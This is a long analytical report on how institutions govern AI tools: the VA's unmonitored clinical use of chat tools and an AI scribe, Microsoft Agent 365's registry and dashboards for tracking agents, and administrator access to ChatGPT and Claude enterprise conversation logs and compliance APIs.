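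The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for a decision for some purposes, including patient diagnosis and treatment. An official who disagrees must explain why in writing, and the agency must publish a summary. VA's 2025 inventory lists 215 high-impact uses and 152 others. It has a category for uses that VA presumed to be high-impact but decided were not, and Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that the category is empty. The inventory therefore has no record of VA considering and rejecting the presumption for any use, including the chat tools.

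The problem arises because the rules classify individual uses, while VA supplied a tool that could have thousands of them. According to MeriTalk, the inventory describes VA GPT as a tool for administrative tasks. The lower classification would make sense if that were its only use. The description became outdated once clinicians began drafting notes with VA GPT, but VA had no clinical usage data to prompt it to reconsider. Because the classification removed the requirement to monitor use, VA was unlikely to learn that the classification was wrong.

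This also means that VA's public assurance of monitoring doesn't cover the chat tools. In Military Times' *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026), a VA spokesperson said that deployed high-impact uses are "continuously monitored".

The scribe's use is much easier to count. *Ambient AI Scribe Gives Veterans More Face Time, Less Screen Time*, by Eilers, reports that 46 clinicians at VA's health system in the Ozarks had used it for more than 22,600 notes. A clinician reviews, edits and approves each note. But VA deletes the data captured during the appointment after 30 days, so if a patient finds an error three months later, nobody can check the note against the conversation. Keeping recordings of millions of private appointments for longer would also carry risks.

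### The leaders' case for fast access

VA's AI leaders had reasons for putting access first. In its AI strategy, VA (2025) estimated that a VA GPT pilot saved each user about 10 hours a month at a cost of $1.25 per user, or 12.5 cents per hour saved. Some of that time could go to patients. In Military Times' *VA uses hundreds of AI systems* (2026), former VA doctor Charles Faulk said the burden of writing notes had probably tripled in 25 years. Helen Cooper, a veteran and retired VA nurse, preferred AI to overworked staff who fill charts with "absolute nonsense". A fair test would compare AI-assisted notes with those that tired clinicians write alone, which also contain errors.

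The leaders told VA OIG that the chat tools were like search engines and that users were responsible for what they did with the answers. They had put rapid access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One said the instruction was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This is close to the wording of M-25-21, which directs agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy and let officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level". After the January warning, a VA official told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians used AI only for support and that staff always made care decisions.

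A footnote in the memorandum gives some support for that last point. It says that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself, if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. An example would be a clinician using a chat tool to tidy the grammar of a note.

VA OIG rejected the search-engine comparison because a search engine finds links to existing pages, while a chat tool combines and rewrites its sources into new text. It also noted that the same memorandum requires safeguards in proportion to the expected risks. The leaders' argument about human oversight also conflicts with Vought's text, under which a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. VA had already classed the scribe as high-impact even though a clinician approves every note.

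The inspectors have the better argument about notes and summaries. A clinician can correct the draft on the screen, but can't tell that the same prompt has omitted allergies for 40 colleagues unless somebody reviews many records. M-25-21 gives the job of accepting risk to "trained and accountable" officials, a description that doesn't fit every employee who uses a chat tool. Charles Worthington, then VA's technology chief, said in GovCIO's *VA to Roll Out Ambient Listening Pilots at 10 Facilities* that AI systems need the same authorisation as any other system before they receive veterans' data. This security check protects the data but doesn't test whether a summary is complete.

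Better coordination would have taken little effort. The AI teams introduced the chat tools without involving the patient safety center, whose AI lead reported having only one meeting about AI with VA's digital health office. In 2025 the center asked the Defense Department's health agency, which shares the incident system, to add AI to the list of causes, but got no formal decision.

### What VA has agreed to do

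VA OIG recommended that VA's health chief:

1. review current use of the chat tools, define which clinical uses are allowed and who oversees them, and plan how to reduce the risks;
2. evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should apply to clinical use of the chat tools;
3. build AI into existing patient safety programs and train staff to report AI-related incidents.

VA agreed with the second and third, and agreed "in principle" with the first. It set a target of April 2027 for all three, 15 months after the first warning. It plans to write guidance on testing, monitoring, training and transparency, and to update the incident system to track AI. The patient safety center already has a representative on a VA committee that assesses AI.

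The plan also includes penalties for inappropriate use, which may deter reckless behaviour. But a nurse who fears punishment is less likely to report that an AI summary caused an error. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend voluntary, blinded reporting of AI-related incidents. VA should keep incident reports separate from discipline, except in cases of deliberate misuse.

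After publication, VA OIG listed all three recommendations as open. John Bartrum, the health chief who signed VA's response, left in July 2026. His acting successor, John Figueroa, named AI Scribe among the technologies to keep adopting, according to FedScoop's *VA taps familiar face as acting health secretary overseeing EHR work*. In September, VA was planning to expand the scribe gradually under a department-wide contract, according to *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026). That month, seven months before the guidance was due, a VA dentistry symposium presented the chat tools Copilot and VA GPT to clinical staff as handling patient information securely, according to Bolanos's *Trust, Technology, and Transformation*.

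### A minimal label for AI-assisted records

The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence. In an appendix to VA OIG's report, they name the tool, describe its purpose, and state that they checked its output against the sources and take responsibility for the text. This disclosure is sensible for a single report, but a hospital with millions of notes needs a label that software can search.

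The label could be a short version of a decision record. It would need to list the tool and its version, the time, the type of task, an identifier for the prompt, the part of the note that AI drafted, and the clinician who approved it. It should also link to a stored copy of the original draft and to the material the clinician supplied.

The prompt identifier could save staff a lot of work. Suppose they discover that a popular prompt omits allergies. They have used AI for 30,000 notes that month, 400 of them with this prompt. Checking those 400 at five minutes each would take about 33 hours. If the label recorded only that AI had helped, staff would have to check all 30,000, which would take 2,500 hours.

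Labels could also improve incident reports. When someone reports a medication error, the system could check the patient's recent notes for labels and fill in the AI field automatically. The reporter wouldn't need to know that AI had written anything, though an investigator would still have to determine whether the AI contributed to the error.

The patient and any doctor who later relies on a note should be able to see the label. Safety staff need to search the labels and open the original drafts when they investigate a problem. For most leaders, monthly counts by tool and task would be enough.

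Editing makes the label harder to interpret. A clinician may rewrite nearly all of a draft or sign it unchanged, and both notes would have the same label. Software can compare the draft with the final text, but the number of words changed is a weak guide to how much the edit matters. Changing "no chest pain" to "chest pain" removes only one word but could change the treatment.

Retyped text is harder to trace because it enters the record without a label showing that it came from AI. The same is true of copied and pasted text unless the chat tool and the health record exchange data. VA might therefore have to rely on clinicians to tick a box when they use AI, and some will forget. Others may use a chat tool to think through a diagnosis and then write the note themselves, so AI influences the care without supplying any text. Labels can also disappear when a colleague copies an old note into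 a new one.

VA could estimate how many labels are missing by comparing two logs, one of chat sessions and one of signed notes. Suppose that after 1,000 chat sessions the clinician signed a note within half an hour, and 600 of those notes have a label. Up to 400 labels are missing, though some of those clinicians will have used the tool for something else. Safety staff could pick 50 of the 400 unlabelled notes at random and ask the clinicians who signed them what they used the tool for. Until then, staff shouldn't treat unlabelled notes as free of AI, or use them as the comparison group when measuring whether AI makes records less accurate.

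## Microsoft Agent 365: tracking many AI agents at once

VA clinicians can read a chat tool's answer before they copy any of it into a patient's record. An AI agent acts through tools such as a mailbox or a database, so it could change the record before anyone checks the change. A large institution can have hundreds of agents, and its staff may have built many of them without telling the IT department. Microsoft's Agent 365 lists an organisation's agents and charts what they do. Microsoft introduced it in November 2025 and made it generally available on 1 May 2026.

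### Why agents need other measures than chat tools

Suppose a university has an agent that reads suppliers' invoices in a mailbox, looks up each order, enters the payment in the accounts system and emails the supplier. If the agent misreads an invoice, the university may pay the wrong amount, whereas a chat tool that made the same mistake would only give a clerk a wrong answer, which the clerk might notice.

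Small error rates also add up over a long task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and steps fail independently, a 20-step task finishes without an error only 82% of the time. Administrators can't tell which step failed from a rating of the agent's final message, so they need a record of every tool the agent used and what it did with each one.

Administrators also need to know whose permissions the agent was using. Microsoft's guide to its agent registry describes delegated permissions, which let an agent act for a signed-in user, and application permissions, which let it act without one, sometimes across the whole organisation.

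The invoice agent works through the night, so it needs application permissions. Nobody types prompts to it, so it would rank at the bottom of a chart of agents by number of users, even though it can spend the university's money. Better measures would be the number of payments it enters, the share that staff later reverse, and any attempts to open files unrelated to invoices.

### What the dashboard displays

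Microsoft's own pages are good evidence of what Agent 365 displays, but not of how well it detects harmful agents. *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) describes the version Microsoft released in May, and Microsoft's online guide defines the main figures.

| Part of the dashboard | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Each known agent, with details such as its publisher, platform, owner and permissions | Details that some platforms don't supply |
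| Agents without owners | Agents with nobody assigned to them | Owners who never look at their agents |
| Active users | People who used an agent in the past 30 days | Agents that work without prompts |
| Sessions | How often people use each agent | Whether the work was any good |
| Run-time | Hours from the start of each request to its completion | Whether a slow agent is busy or stuck |
| Exceptions | Agents with errors in their conversations | Wrong actions that cause no error |
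| Risk flags | Serious warnings from Microsoft's security products | Harm those products don't recognise |
| Map | Connections between agents, users and tools | Agents that send no activity data |
| Shadow AI | Unapproved agents on company computers | Agents Microsoft can't yet detect |

A session without exceptions can still contain a mistake. If the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier and the accounts system accepts the payment, the session may have no exception. Run-time is hard to interpret without the number of sessions. An agent with 400 hours of run-time could have had 1,200 sessions of 20 minutes or 24,000 sessions of one minute, and a sudden change from one pattern to the other would be worth investigating.

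The map can display a single agent with its 50 busiest users and 50 most-used tools. According to Microsoft, it highlights the line to a tool if more than 1% of calls to that tool had exceptions. One failure in 20 calls (5%) would trigger the highlighting, but 400 failures in 50,000 calls (0.8%) would not. Administrators should therefore check the number of failures as well as the highlighting.

The Shadow AI page began as a preview that could find OpenClaw, an agent people install on their own machines, on Windows devices. Administrators could also block common ways of running it. *Agent 365 Enhanced With Granular Controls for AI Agents Running Locally* (Smith, 2026) reported that by July, Microsoft was adding local agents to the main registry.

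Administrators can export the list of agents and their activity data. They should do this every month, because the overview covers at most 30 days and most of its usage figures start only when the organisation activates its licences. Without saved copies, a university may be unable to compare this October with last October.

Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month when bought on its own, according to Microsoft's launch announcement. For 2,000 staff who use agents, that comes to $360,000 a year. Microsoft says viewing the inventory needs no specific licence, so a small institution could start by finding out which agents it has.

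### Who sees what, and who can act

Microsoft's *New AI Reader role for Agent 365 (read-only access)* (2026) announced a role that lets people view agents' usage, health and settings but not change anything. Before 2026, an organisation might have given someone who only needed to monitor its agents far more power than the job required. The table combines Microsoft's list of administrator roles with its descriptions of two newer dashboards, for team managers and budget owners.

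| Role | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Reader, Global Reader | Registry, usage and settings | Nothing |
| Security Reader, Security Administrator | Registry and usage | Nothing in the registry |
| AI Administrator, Global Administrator | Registry, usage and settings | Can approve, block and delete agents, and assign owners |
| Team manager | Use of agents in their own teams | Nothing |
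| Budget owner | Costs in their part of the organisation | Spending limits, with the right permission |

A compliance officer at the university could be an AI Reader, and one or two people in IT would be AI Administrators. Microsoft recommends keeping the Global Administrator role for emergencies, because it covers much more than agents.

Microsoft explained in a demonstration that IT administrators see only unresolved alerts of high or critical severity, while security analysts can also open lower-priority and resolved ones. This keeps the administrators' list short, but an administrator could approve wider use of an agent without knowing that it had set off six minor alerts that month. Security analysts should therefore have a say in such approvals.

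The managers' view is less detailed. Microsoft scheduled it for September and said it would leave out groups below a minimum size (*Agent 365 dashboard for managers*, 2026). Microsoft also advised organisations to discuss the view with their works council, which represents employees in some countries. The single-agent map reveals more, because it names an agent's most active users unless the organisation has chosen to hide names in reports.

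In practice, the roles may not work as the table suggests. Rencore, which sells its own tool for governing agents, describes in its *Agent 365 Q&A* a webinar at which someone with only the AI Administrator role couldn't see the menus for tools, devices and the marketplace. Rencore adds that staff still have to set up many controls in three other Microsoft products. Before relying on a role, an institution should sign in to an account that has it and check what the account can do.

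The AI Administrator role also needs oversight. In its March 2026 notice *AI Admin RBAC updates*, Microsoft gave the role wider powers over agents and their sign-in credentials, and told organisations to remove the role from anyone who shouldn't be able to grant permissions for the whole organisation. Separation of duties would also require someone other than the AI Administrators to review the log of their changes.

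Each agent needs somebody who understands its work. Microsoft (2026) distinguishes an agent's owner from its sponsor and its manager. The sponsor is usually responsible for the business side, and the manager can request access for the agent but can't modify or delete it. The invoice agent's owner might be the developer who built it, and its sponsor the head of accounts payable. If the developer leaves, Agent 365 can automatically assign a new owner to some kinds of agent. The agent then drops off the list of agents without owners, but the new owner may know nothing about it, so the sponsor should confirm the handover.

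### A thousand false alarms for nine real ones

Most unusual sessions are harmless, so finding the rare harmful ones takes a lot of work. Suppose the university's agents complete 100,000 sessions in a month, and 10 are harmful, such as an agent paying a false invoice or emailing a student's file to a stranger. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

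The detector flags 9 of the 10 harmful sessions, but it also flags 1% of the other 99,990, or about 1,000. Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts therefore involve a harmful session. At five minutes each, the 1,009 alerts take 84 hours to review, which is more than two weeks of full-time work. The reviewer reaches a harmful session about once every nine hours, and could easily dismiss it by mistake after a day of false alarms.

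Reducing the detector's false alarms would help much more than making it more sensitive, which would add at most one more real alert. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions instead of 1%, the review would take about 9 hours. For half of all alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 11,000 harmless sessions.

A second check can also reduce the work. If it keeps 8 of the 9 real alerts and removes 95% of the false ones, the reviewer has 58 alerts to read, which takes less than five hours. This depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both flag any email with an attachment, they will mostly produce the same false alerts.

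### Ranking the alerts and sampling the rest

If the university can spare only ten hours a month, its reviewer can read 120 of the 1,009 alerts and should start with those involving the most potential damage. One method is to multiply the chance that an alert is real by the cost if it is. A 2% chance of a false $50,000 payment scores $1,000, while a 50% chance of a misaddressed newsletter that would cost $100 to correct scores $50. Sorting only by the detector's confidence would put the newsletter first.

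The costs are partly guesses, and nobody can put an exact price on leaking a student's medical file. Broad bands such as "low" and "critical" may be good enough.

Ranking still leaves most sessions unread, including all those the detector never flagged. A random sample gives every session a chance of review. Suppose staff pick 300 of the month's sessions at random and find no faults. If 1% of all sessions were faulty, the chance of picking 300 good ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The university can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of sessions sampled is a shortcut to the same answer.

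But 1% of 100,000 sessions is 1,000, so a clean sample could easily miss the 10 harmful sessions in the example. A sample of 300 would include one of them only about 3% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, staff would have to read about 26,000 sessions, which would take more than 2,000 hours.

Sampling is much better at finding common faults. If the agents made the same kind of mistake in 2% of sessions, a sample of 300, which would take 25 hours to review, would almost certainly include an example, even if the detector had never flagged that kind of mistake.

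This estimate also depends on reviewers recognising faults. If they miss half of them, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the rate below about 2% instead of 1%. An agent with only 200 of the 100,000 sessions is more likely than not to be missing from the sample, so staff should also read a few sessions from each agent that can spend money or open private files.

### One display for several vendors

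To judge a flagged session, a reviewer needs to see what the agent did. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording the activity of software. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *Traccia*, a paper about their company's own platform for governing AI, explain how it applies to agents. A trace follows one request from beginning to end. It consists of spans, each of which records one step, how long it took and which step it belonged to. A trace from the invoice agent might contain these spans:

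| Tool | Time taken | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | 1 second | Opened an invoice for $4,800 |
| Orders database | 2 seconds | Found an order for $480 |
| Accounts system | 1 second | Entered a payment of $4,800 |
| Mailbox | 1 second | Told the supplier to expect the payment |

No step failed, but a reviewer can see at once that the agent paid ten times the amount of the order. The university could add a rule that flags every trace in which the payment differs from the order amount. This rule would probably raise far fewer false alarms than a general search for unusual behaviour.

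Vendors often record the same facts under different names. If one records a step as a "tool call" and another as an "action", a dashboard has to translate one into the other before it can add them up. OpenTelemetry defines standard names for common facts, such as the prompt and the number of tokens. If all its vendors use these names, the university can count failed steps or compare costs for all its agents on one screen.

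The format doesn't require vendors to record every step, though, and a trace doesn't prevent an agent's actions. Naik and colleagues therefore distinguish observing a system from governing it. Traces can also contain private text. Microsoft's security product Sentinel, for example, can collect users' prompts and the data that tools return to agents. Access to such traces needs the same care as access to employees' conversations with ChatGPT or Claude.

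### What a registry still misses

The registry can list an agent but contain little information about it. In a Microsoft demonstration, the entry for an unmanaged agent built on Amazon's platform showed little more than its creation date and publisher. The presenter said that administrators can't see exactly what such an agent is accessing until its developer gives it a Microsoft identity.

According to Rencore, Agent 365 can import lists of agents from four outside platforms, run by Google, Amazon, Databricks and Salesforce. Other vendors must connect their agents themselves. If they don't, administrators may discover that an agent exists but can't control what it does. Rencore also says that some of Microsoft's own agents, including those made with its simple Agent Builder tool, appear in the registry but can't have the identity that the stronger security controls require. Ordinary staff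 are especially likely to build agents with this tool. Rencore profits from pointing out such gaps, but its account is specific enough for an institution to check.

The counts can be wrong. An administrator on Microsoft's community forum reported that the home page listed 358 agents without owners, while the registry, which contained 372 agents, listed none. The administrator then created a user account, made two agents with it and deleted the account. The registry still listed no agents without owners. Another forum user reported that agents weren't flagged as risky after activity that should have triggered a flag. These posts don't show how common the problems are, or whether Microsoft has since fixed them. Any institution can repeat the deleted-account test, and should do so before relying on a count of zero.

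Moving a registry can also create gaps in it. In May 2026, Microsoft moved its agent registry from Entra, its identity product, to Agent 365. Developers who had registered agents through the old programming interface would have to register them again, according to Asböck in *Agent Registry is moving from Microsoft Entra to Agent 365*. The agents themselves kept working, so an agent missing from the new registry had not necessarily stopped.

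A second list can help estimate how many agents are missing from the registry. Suppose the registry contains 120 agents, and the university finds 50 by looking through software bills and asking departments. If the registry includes 40 of those 50, it probably covers about 80% of all agents, which would put the total at 150, with 30 missing. The true number could well be higher, because an agent hidden from the IT department may be missing from both lists.

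### What usage figures show

Agent 365 counts someone as an active user if they sent a prompt to an agent and received a response in the past 30 days. A lecturer who tried an agent once and gave up counts as much as an administrator who uses it all day. The figure measures how many people used agents recently, but not how much the agents helped them.

Usage figures become even less informative if managers rank or reward staff by their use of AI. An employee can raise their score without doing more useful work by splitting one task into ten sessions, asking for summaries that nobody will read, or leaving a slow agent running over lunch.

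Business Analytics, a newer part of Agent 365, identifies the heaviest users. Microsoft suggests surveying them to learn what works and sharing the answers with their colleagues. This is a reasonable use of the ranking as long as nobody's pay or promotion depends on it. The software also estimates the value of AI from the time a person would need for comparable work. A report that would take an analyst three hours is therefore valued at three hours of the analyst's time, even if nobody needed it. The university would learn more by checking whether it now pays invoices sooner and with fewer corrections.

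Accurate figures can mislead too. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that people often compare systems using data collected only for monitoring or legal reporting. In their main example, California required self-driving car companies to report how often their test cars disengaged from automated driving. The companies tested on different roads and in different conditions, so a company with fewer disengagements might have had a safer car or an easier route.

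The same mistake is easy to make with agents. Suppose the university has two invoice agents and wants to keep the better one.

| Agent | Errors on foreign invoices | Errors on domestic invoices | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 in 1,000 (4%) | 2 in 1,000 (0.2%) | 42 in 2,000 (2.1%) |
| B | 6 in 100 (6%) | 8 in 1,900 (0.4%) | 14 in 2,000 (0.7%) |

Agent A has three times the error rate of agent B overall, but a lower rate on each kind of invoice. It looks worse overall because it handles far more of the difficult ones. Agent B made only six errors on foreign invoices, so the university should collect more data before choosing between them.

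Lin and colleagues recommend starting with the claim and working out what evidence it needs. For the invoice agents, that means defining an error, giving both agents a similar mix of invoices and checking their work in the same way. The paper doesn't test this approach, but the advice is sound and takes little effort to follow if the institution plans the logs before launch.

Lin and colleagues accept that monitoring data remain valuable for finding incidents and fixing systems. Usage counts also help administrators keep track of which agents are in use. An agent with no sessions for three months may no longer need access to the accounts system, though staff should first check that it doesn't run only at the end of the year.

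They are also necessary for controlling costs. Microsoft charges for advanced AI tasks in credits, which currently cost one cent each. If an agent uses 60,000 credits to process 1,200 invoices, the work costs $600, or 50 cents per invoice. Administrators can set monthly limits, but the service stops when usage reaches the limit. If an agent pays suppliers, someone with the authority to raise the limit needs a warning well before that happens.

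## ChatGPT and Claude for organisations: who can read and export conversations

Chat logs consist almost entirely of private text, whereas a trace of an agent paying an invoice may contain only a line or two. Employees and students use chatbots to draft complaints, ask about symptoms and check things they would rather not ask a colleague. ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu (OpenAI's version for universities) and Claude Enterprise all let an organisation's administrators see how people use the chatbot, and let a few of those administrators read what people wrote. The vendors' help pages are good evidence of what administrators can do, but not of how often they do it.

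### What administrators can see

In a ChatGPT workspace, an Owner outranks an Admin. A Claude organisation has a Primary Owner above its Owners and Admins. The more detailed records come through an API, which lets one program request data from another. The requesting program identifies itself with a key, a secret code that carries a set of permissions. The table combines OpenAI's *Managing Admin keys in Admin Console* and Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* with the vendors' pages on each kind of record.

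| Record | Who can grant access | Role or permission needed | Export | How far back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT usage totals | Owner | Analytics viewer, Admin or Owner role | Spreadsheet with a row per user | 12 months |
| Claude usage totals | Primary Owner, for API keys | Admin or Owner role, or an analytics key | Spreadsheet of each user's spending | 90 days for the spreadsheet, a year for some charts |
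| ChatGPT activity events | Owner, or Admin for some logs | Key for that type of log | Log files, one event per line | 30 days |
| Claude activity events | Primary Owner or Owner | Owner role, or a key that can read activities | Spreadsheet, or records through the API | 180 days in the spreadsheet, 6 years through the API |
| ChatGPT conversations | Owner only | Key with the "Conversation messages" permission | Log files, one message per line | 30 days |
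| Claude conversations | Primary Owner or Owner | Key that can read user data | Chats, files and projects | Until the institution's retention period ends or the user deletes the chat |
| ChatGPT agent activity | Owner, or Admin if OpenAI allows it for that log | Key for that type of log | Log files, one event per line | 30 days |
| Claude agent transcripts | Primary Owner or Owner | Key that can read user data | Transcripts | 6 years by default on users' own computers, no fixed period in the cloud |

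Anyone who holds a key can use it, whatever their role in ChatGPT. If an Owner creates a key that can read messages and gives it to a contractor's software, the people who control that software can read the messages. OpenAI warns that an Owner's new key can have every permission and no expiry date by default. An institution therefore needs a list of its keys and their holders as well as a list of its administrators.

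### Usage totals with names attached

Usage reports for both products identify individual users. The user report in OpenAI's *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* lists each person's name, email address, number of messages, rank within the workspace and last active day. Claude's dashboard names the members with the most chats, according to Anthropic's *View usage analytics for Team and Enterprise plans*, and its spending report gives each person's requests and costs for each model. None of these reports includes message text, but they would let a head of department see that a particular lecturer sent 900 messages in May, or none.

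ChatGPT also has a view that sorts conversations into types of task without showing individual prompts or users. Its chart leaves out any group with fewer than 10 members, which makes it harder to identify anyone. Most leaders need only this view, and one or two people could have access to the report that includes names. OpenAI turns the view off by default for workspaces that store their data in the EU.

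### Events that contain text

The simplest way to export data from Claude is for an Owner to click a button, which sends them an email with a link to a spreadsheet of sign-ins, new chats, uploaded files and similar events from the past 180 days. The link works for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's page about the export, the spreadsheet gives chat identifiers but not titles or text. However, the page also lists the new name among the details of any chat that someone renames, so a title such as "Grievance against my supervisor" might appear in the export. An institution can check by renaming a test chat and looking at the export.

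For longer records, Claude's Compliance API includes an Activity Feed, which keeps events for six years. Recording starts only when the customer switches the API on, so a university that does this after an incident will find no earlier events in the feed, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*. It will also have no transcripts of earlier agent sessions on users' computers, though it can still retrieve old chats. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, sensibly advises setting up recording and naming a reviewer before anyone gets access to Claude.

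The boundary between events and content is less clear in ChatGPT. An Admin can't grant access to messages, but may be able to grant access to the log of connected apps. Elastic, which sells log-search software, says this log includes the request sent to the app and any results returned. If an employee asks ChatGPT to find a disciplinary letter in their mailbox, the log could contain both the search and parts of the letter. Administrators should treat the app log as a content log, even though the permissions list puts it beside the sign-in records.

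### Full conversations

OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for 30 days and tells customers who want them for longer to download them continuously. Chats in users' accounts instead follow the customer's own retention setting. If the university downloaded the logs only on the first of each month, it would lose about a day of logs after each of the seven 31-day months. A weekly download would leave about three weeks to notice and repair a failed run.

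ChatGPT users can lock a chat with a PIN, which stops someone who picks up their unlocked laptop from reading it. The messages still appear in the compliance log, where the university can read them. Students could easily assume that the PIN prevents this, so the university should tell them that it doesn't.

Chats in Claude remain available for as long as the customer's retention setting allows, which is indefinitely by default and at least 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. Opening a chat restarts the period. Chats inside a project (a folder of related chats and files) follow the project's retention period instead, which is also indefinite by default. A university that sets a 90-day limit for chats but none for projects will therefore keep its project chats indefinitely.

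When a user deletes a Claude chat, the Compliance API still lists the chat but no longer returns its text, according to Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects*. An employee who suspects an investigation can therefore delete evidence unless the institution has already copied it. The bulk export available to a Primary Owner also lacks the text of deleted chats, according to Anthropic's *Export your organization's data*.

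The institution could copy every chat as it happens, but this would create a second store of private text that somebody has to protect. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* recommends such a copy when a customer must keep material beyond its normal deletion date, and otherwise advises against one. This seems right for most universities. They could start copying particular people's chats once a dispute begins, and accept that a few will already have been deleted.

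### Agent transcripts

Transcripts from Claude's agent products, such as Cowork for office tasks and Claude Code for writing software, contain the user's prompts, Claude's replies, and the tools Claude used with their results. Passwords and personal data in these transcripts are not masked, according to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, so a single transcript can reveal more than months of chat.

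They also leave things out. If a developer runs Claude Code through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, the Compliance API has no transcript of the session. Even a complete transcript shows only what passed between Claude and the user's computer, not everything that happened on the computer. By default, the API cuts each tool result after 10,000 bytes, or roughly 10,000 English characters. An investigator who wants to know whether an agent read page 40 of a contract should request the longer version, which has a limit about a hundred times as high.

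How long a transcript lasts depends on where the agent ran. Transcripts of sessions on users' computers last six years by default, or 30 days if the organisation has switched on Anthropic's settings for American health data. Transcripts of cloud sessions have no default retention period, and users can delete them. ChatGPT's logs last the usual 30 days. They cover its coding agent, Codex, and the agents people build in a workspace, including their runs and any changes to them. If the invoice agent in the previous section had run on ChatGPT and an auditor found its $4,800 payment three months later, the log would survive only if the university had downloaded it.

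### Keys that can both read and erase

Anthropic's Compliance API can retrieve chats and can also delete them, immediately and permanently. It accepts 600 requests a minute, and each request can delete one chat, so someone who stole a key with delete permission could erase up to 36,000 chats in an hour. Reading and deleting have separate permissions, and Anthropic's *Set up the Compliance API* advises customers who need both to use two keys, so that a leaked reading key can't be used to delete anything.

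An honest investigator is also better off without the power to delete chats. Suppose a university investigates a head of department for bullying, and its investigator has a key that can both read and delete chats. If the exported chats contain nothing incriminating, the complainant can suspect that the investigator deleted evidence. If they do contain something incriminating, the head of department's lawyer can suggest that messages giving the other side were deleted. The export alone can't settle either accusation. Claude's Activity Feed helps because it records each use of a key, but it doesn't preserve the deleted text.

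Some security software needs to delete chat content, for example when someone has pasted in a patient's details. Forcepoint's *API keys*, which appears to predate OpenAI's current keys, tells customers to request a single ChatGPT key that can both read and delete. A customer following such instructions should ask whether the product can use separate keys for reading and deleting, or work without deleting.

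A university could divide the powers like this:

| Power | Who might hold it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Create keys | An Owner in IT | A second person approves each key |
| Read conversations | An investigator in the legal or compliance office | The key can't delete, and expires when the case ends |
| Delete conversations | The records manager | Saves a copy first if the material might be evidence |
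| Check how people use the keys | Internal audit | Keeps the activity records in a system the others can't edit |

ChatGPT keys can have an expiry date of up to a year. Claude's compliance keys don't expire, so somebody has to delete them.

Even with separate keys, a Claude Owner can erase evidence by shortening the retention period to 30 days. All chats older than that become due for permanent deletion as soon as the Owner saves the change. The audit log records who made the change. Anthropic says deletion can take several days but warns customers not to rely on the delay to reverse a mistake. A university should require two people to approve any reduction in the retention period.

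Investigators also need to show that nobody altered a file after export. Anthropic advises storing each record with its source, the search that produced it, the time and a hash. A hash is a short code calculated from the record, and it changes if even one character of the record changes. Internal audit could keep the list of hashes while the investigator keeps the files.

### The argument for reading individual conversations

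One argument for letting administrators read individual conversations is that an institution is answerable for what people do with the AI it provides, that it must reconstruct an event to answer for it, and that this requires somebody to read the conversation. Each premise is partly true, and each has a good objection.

*The institution is answerable for how its chatbot is used.* If a lecturer uses it to write false feedback on 60 essays, students will rightly complain to the university. But the university is also answerable for the effects of its monitoring. People who expect a manager to read their questions may stop asking useful ones, such as "I don't understand this safety procedure". Others will move to personal accounts, where the university has no record. The university could compare the number of weekly users before and after announcing a policy on access, though this wouldn't reveal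 what the remaining users had stopped asking. According to OpenAI's *Managing members, workspace roles, and seats in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, ChatGPT Enterprise can also list employees who have personal accounts under their work email addresses, but anyone trying to avoid attention would use a private address.

Institutions should be open about who can access conversations, because people will feel deceived if they discover it later. Anthropic tells members of organisation accounts that their Primary Owner can request exports that may contain their conversations. An institution should also explain when it would read those conversations.

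The Department of Veterans Affairs couldn't identify which medical records its chat tools had helped to write, so it couldn't trace errors back to the tools. That is a strong reason to keep records of chats, but a manager can use the same records to browse employees' conversations. Claude's API can list the chats of one to ten named users from a chosen date. A lawyer needs this for a lawsuit, a manager with a grudge would want it too, and the API works the same way for both. Organisations still need the records, but this risk is a good reason to deny access to anyone who manages the people concerned.

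The premise that reconstruction requires content is the weakest, because less intrusive records are often enough. Activity events can show who uploaded a file and when. The user may be willing to show the chat to an investigator. Tools such as Anthropic's Clio can show patterns across all users without showing their conversations.

Organisations can sometimes prevent problems instead of investigating them afterwards. Anthropic offers "inference hooks", which send each prompt to a server run by the customer's security team or its supplier. The server can block the prompt before Claude answers. This could stop a leak, but software would inspect every prompt, which many employees would find more intrusive than a rare investigation by a person.

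Sometimes administrators can investigate a complaint only by reading the conversation. If a student says the university's chatbot gave the wrong deadline for withdrawing from a course, a record of when the chat took place won't show what the chatbot said. This justifies letting a few people read particular conversations after an incident that less detailed records have failed to explain, but not giving every administrator permanent access.

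### A leak, a student in distress and a curious manager

Suppose an unpublished exam paper appears online, and a university with 3,000 staff suspects that someone uploaded it to Claude and shared the result. Event logs show that 11 people uploaded files from the exams department that week, and exam office records show that 4 of them had the paper. An investigator then reads only those 4 people's chats from that week.

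The argument works well here because the event is known, the university must answer for it, and the list of uploads can't show what the chats contained. The investigator should save the chats immediately, since any of the four could delete them. Finding nothing wouldn't clear anyone, because a person could have used a personal account. The chats could also mislead the investigator about the document, because Claude stores some Word and PDF attachments as plain text, which may leave out hidden comments in the original.

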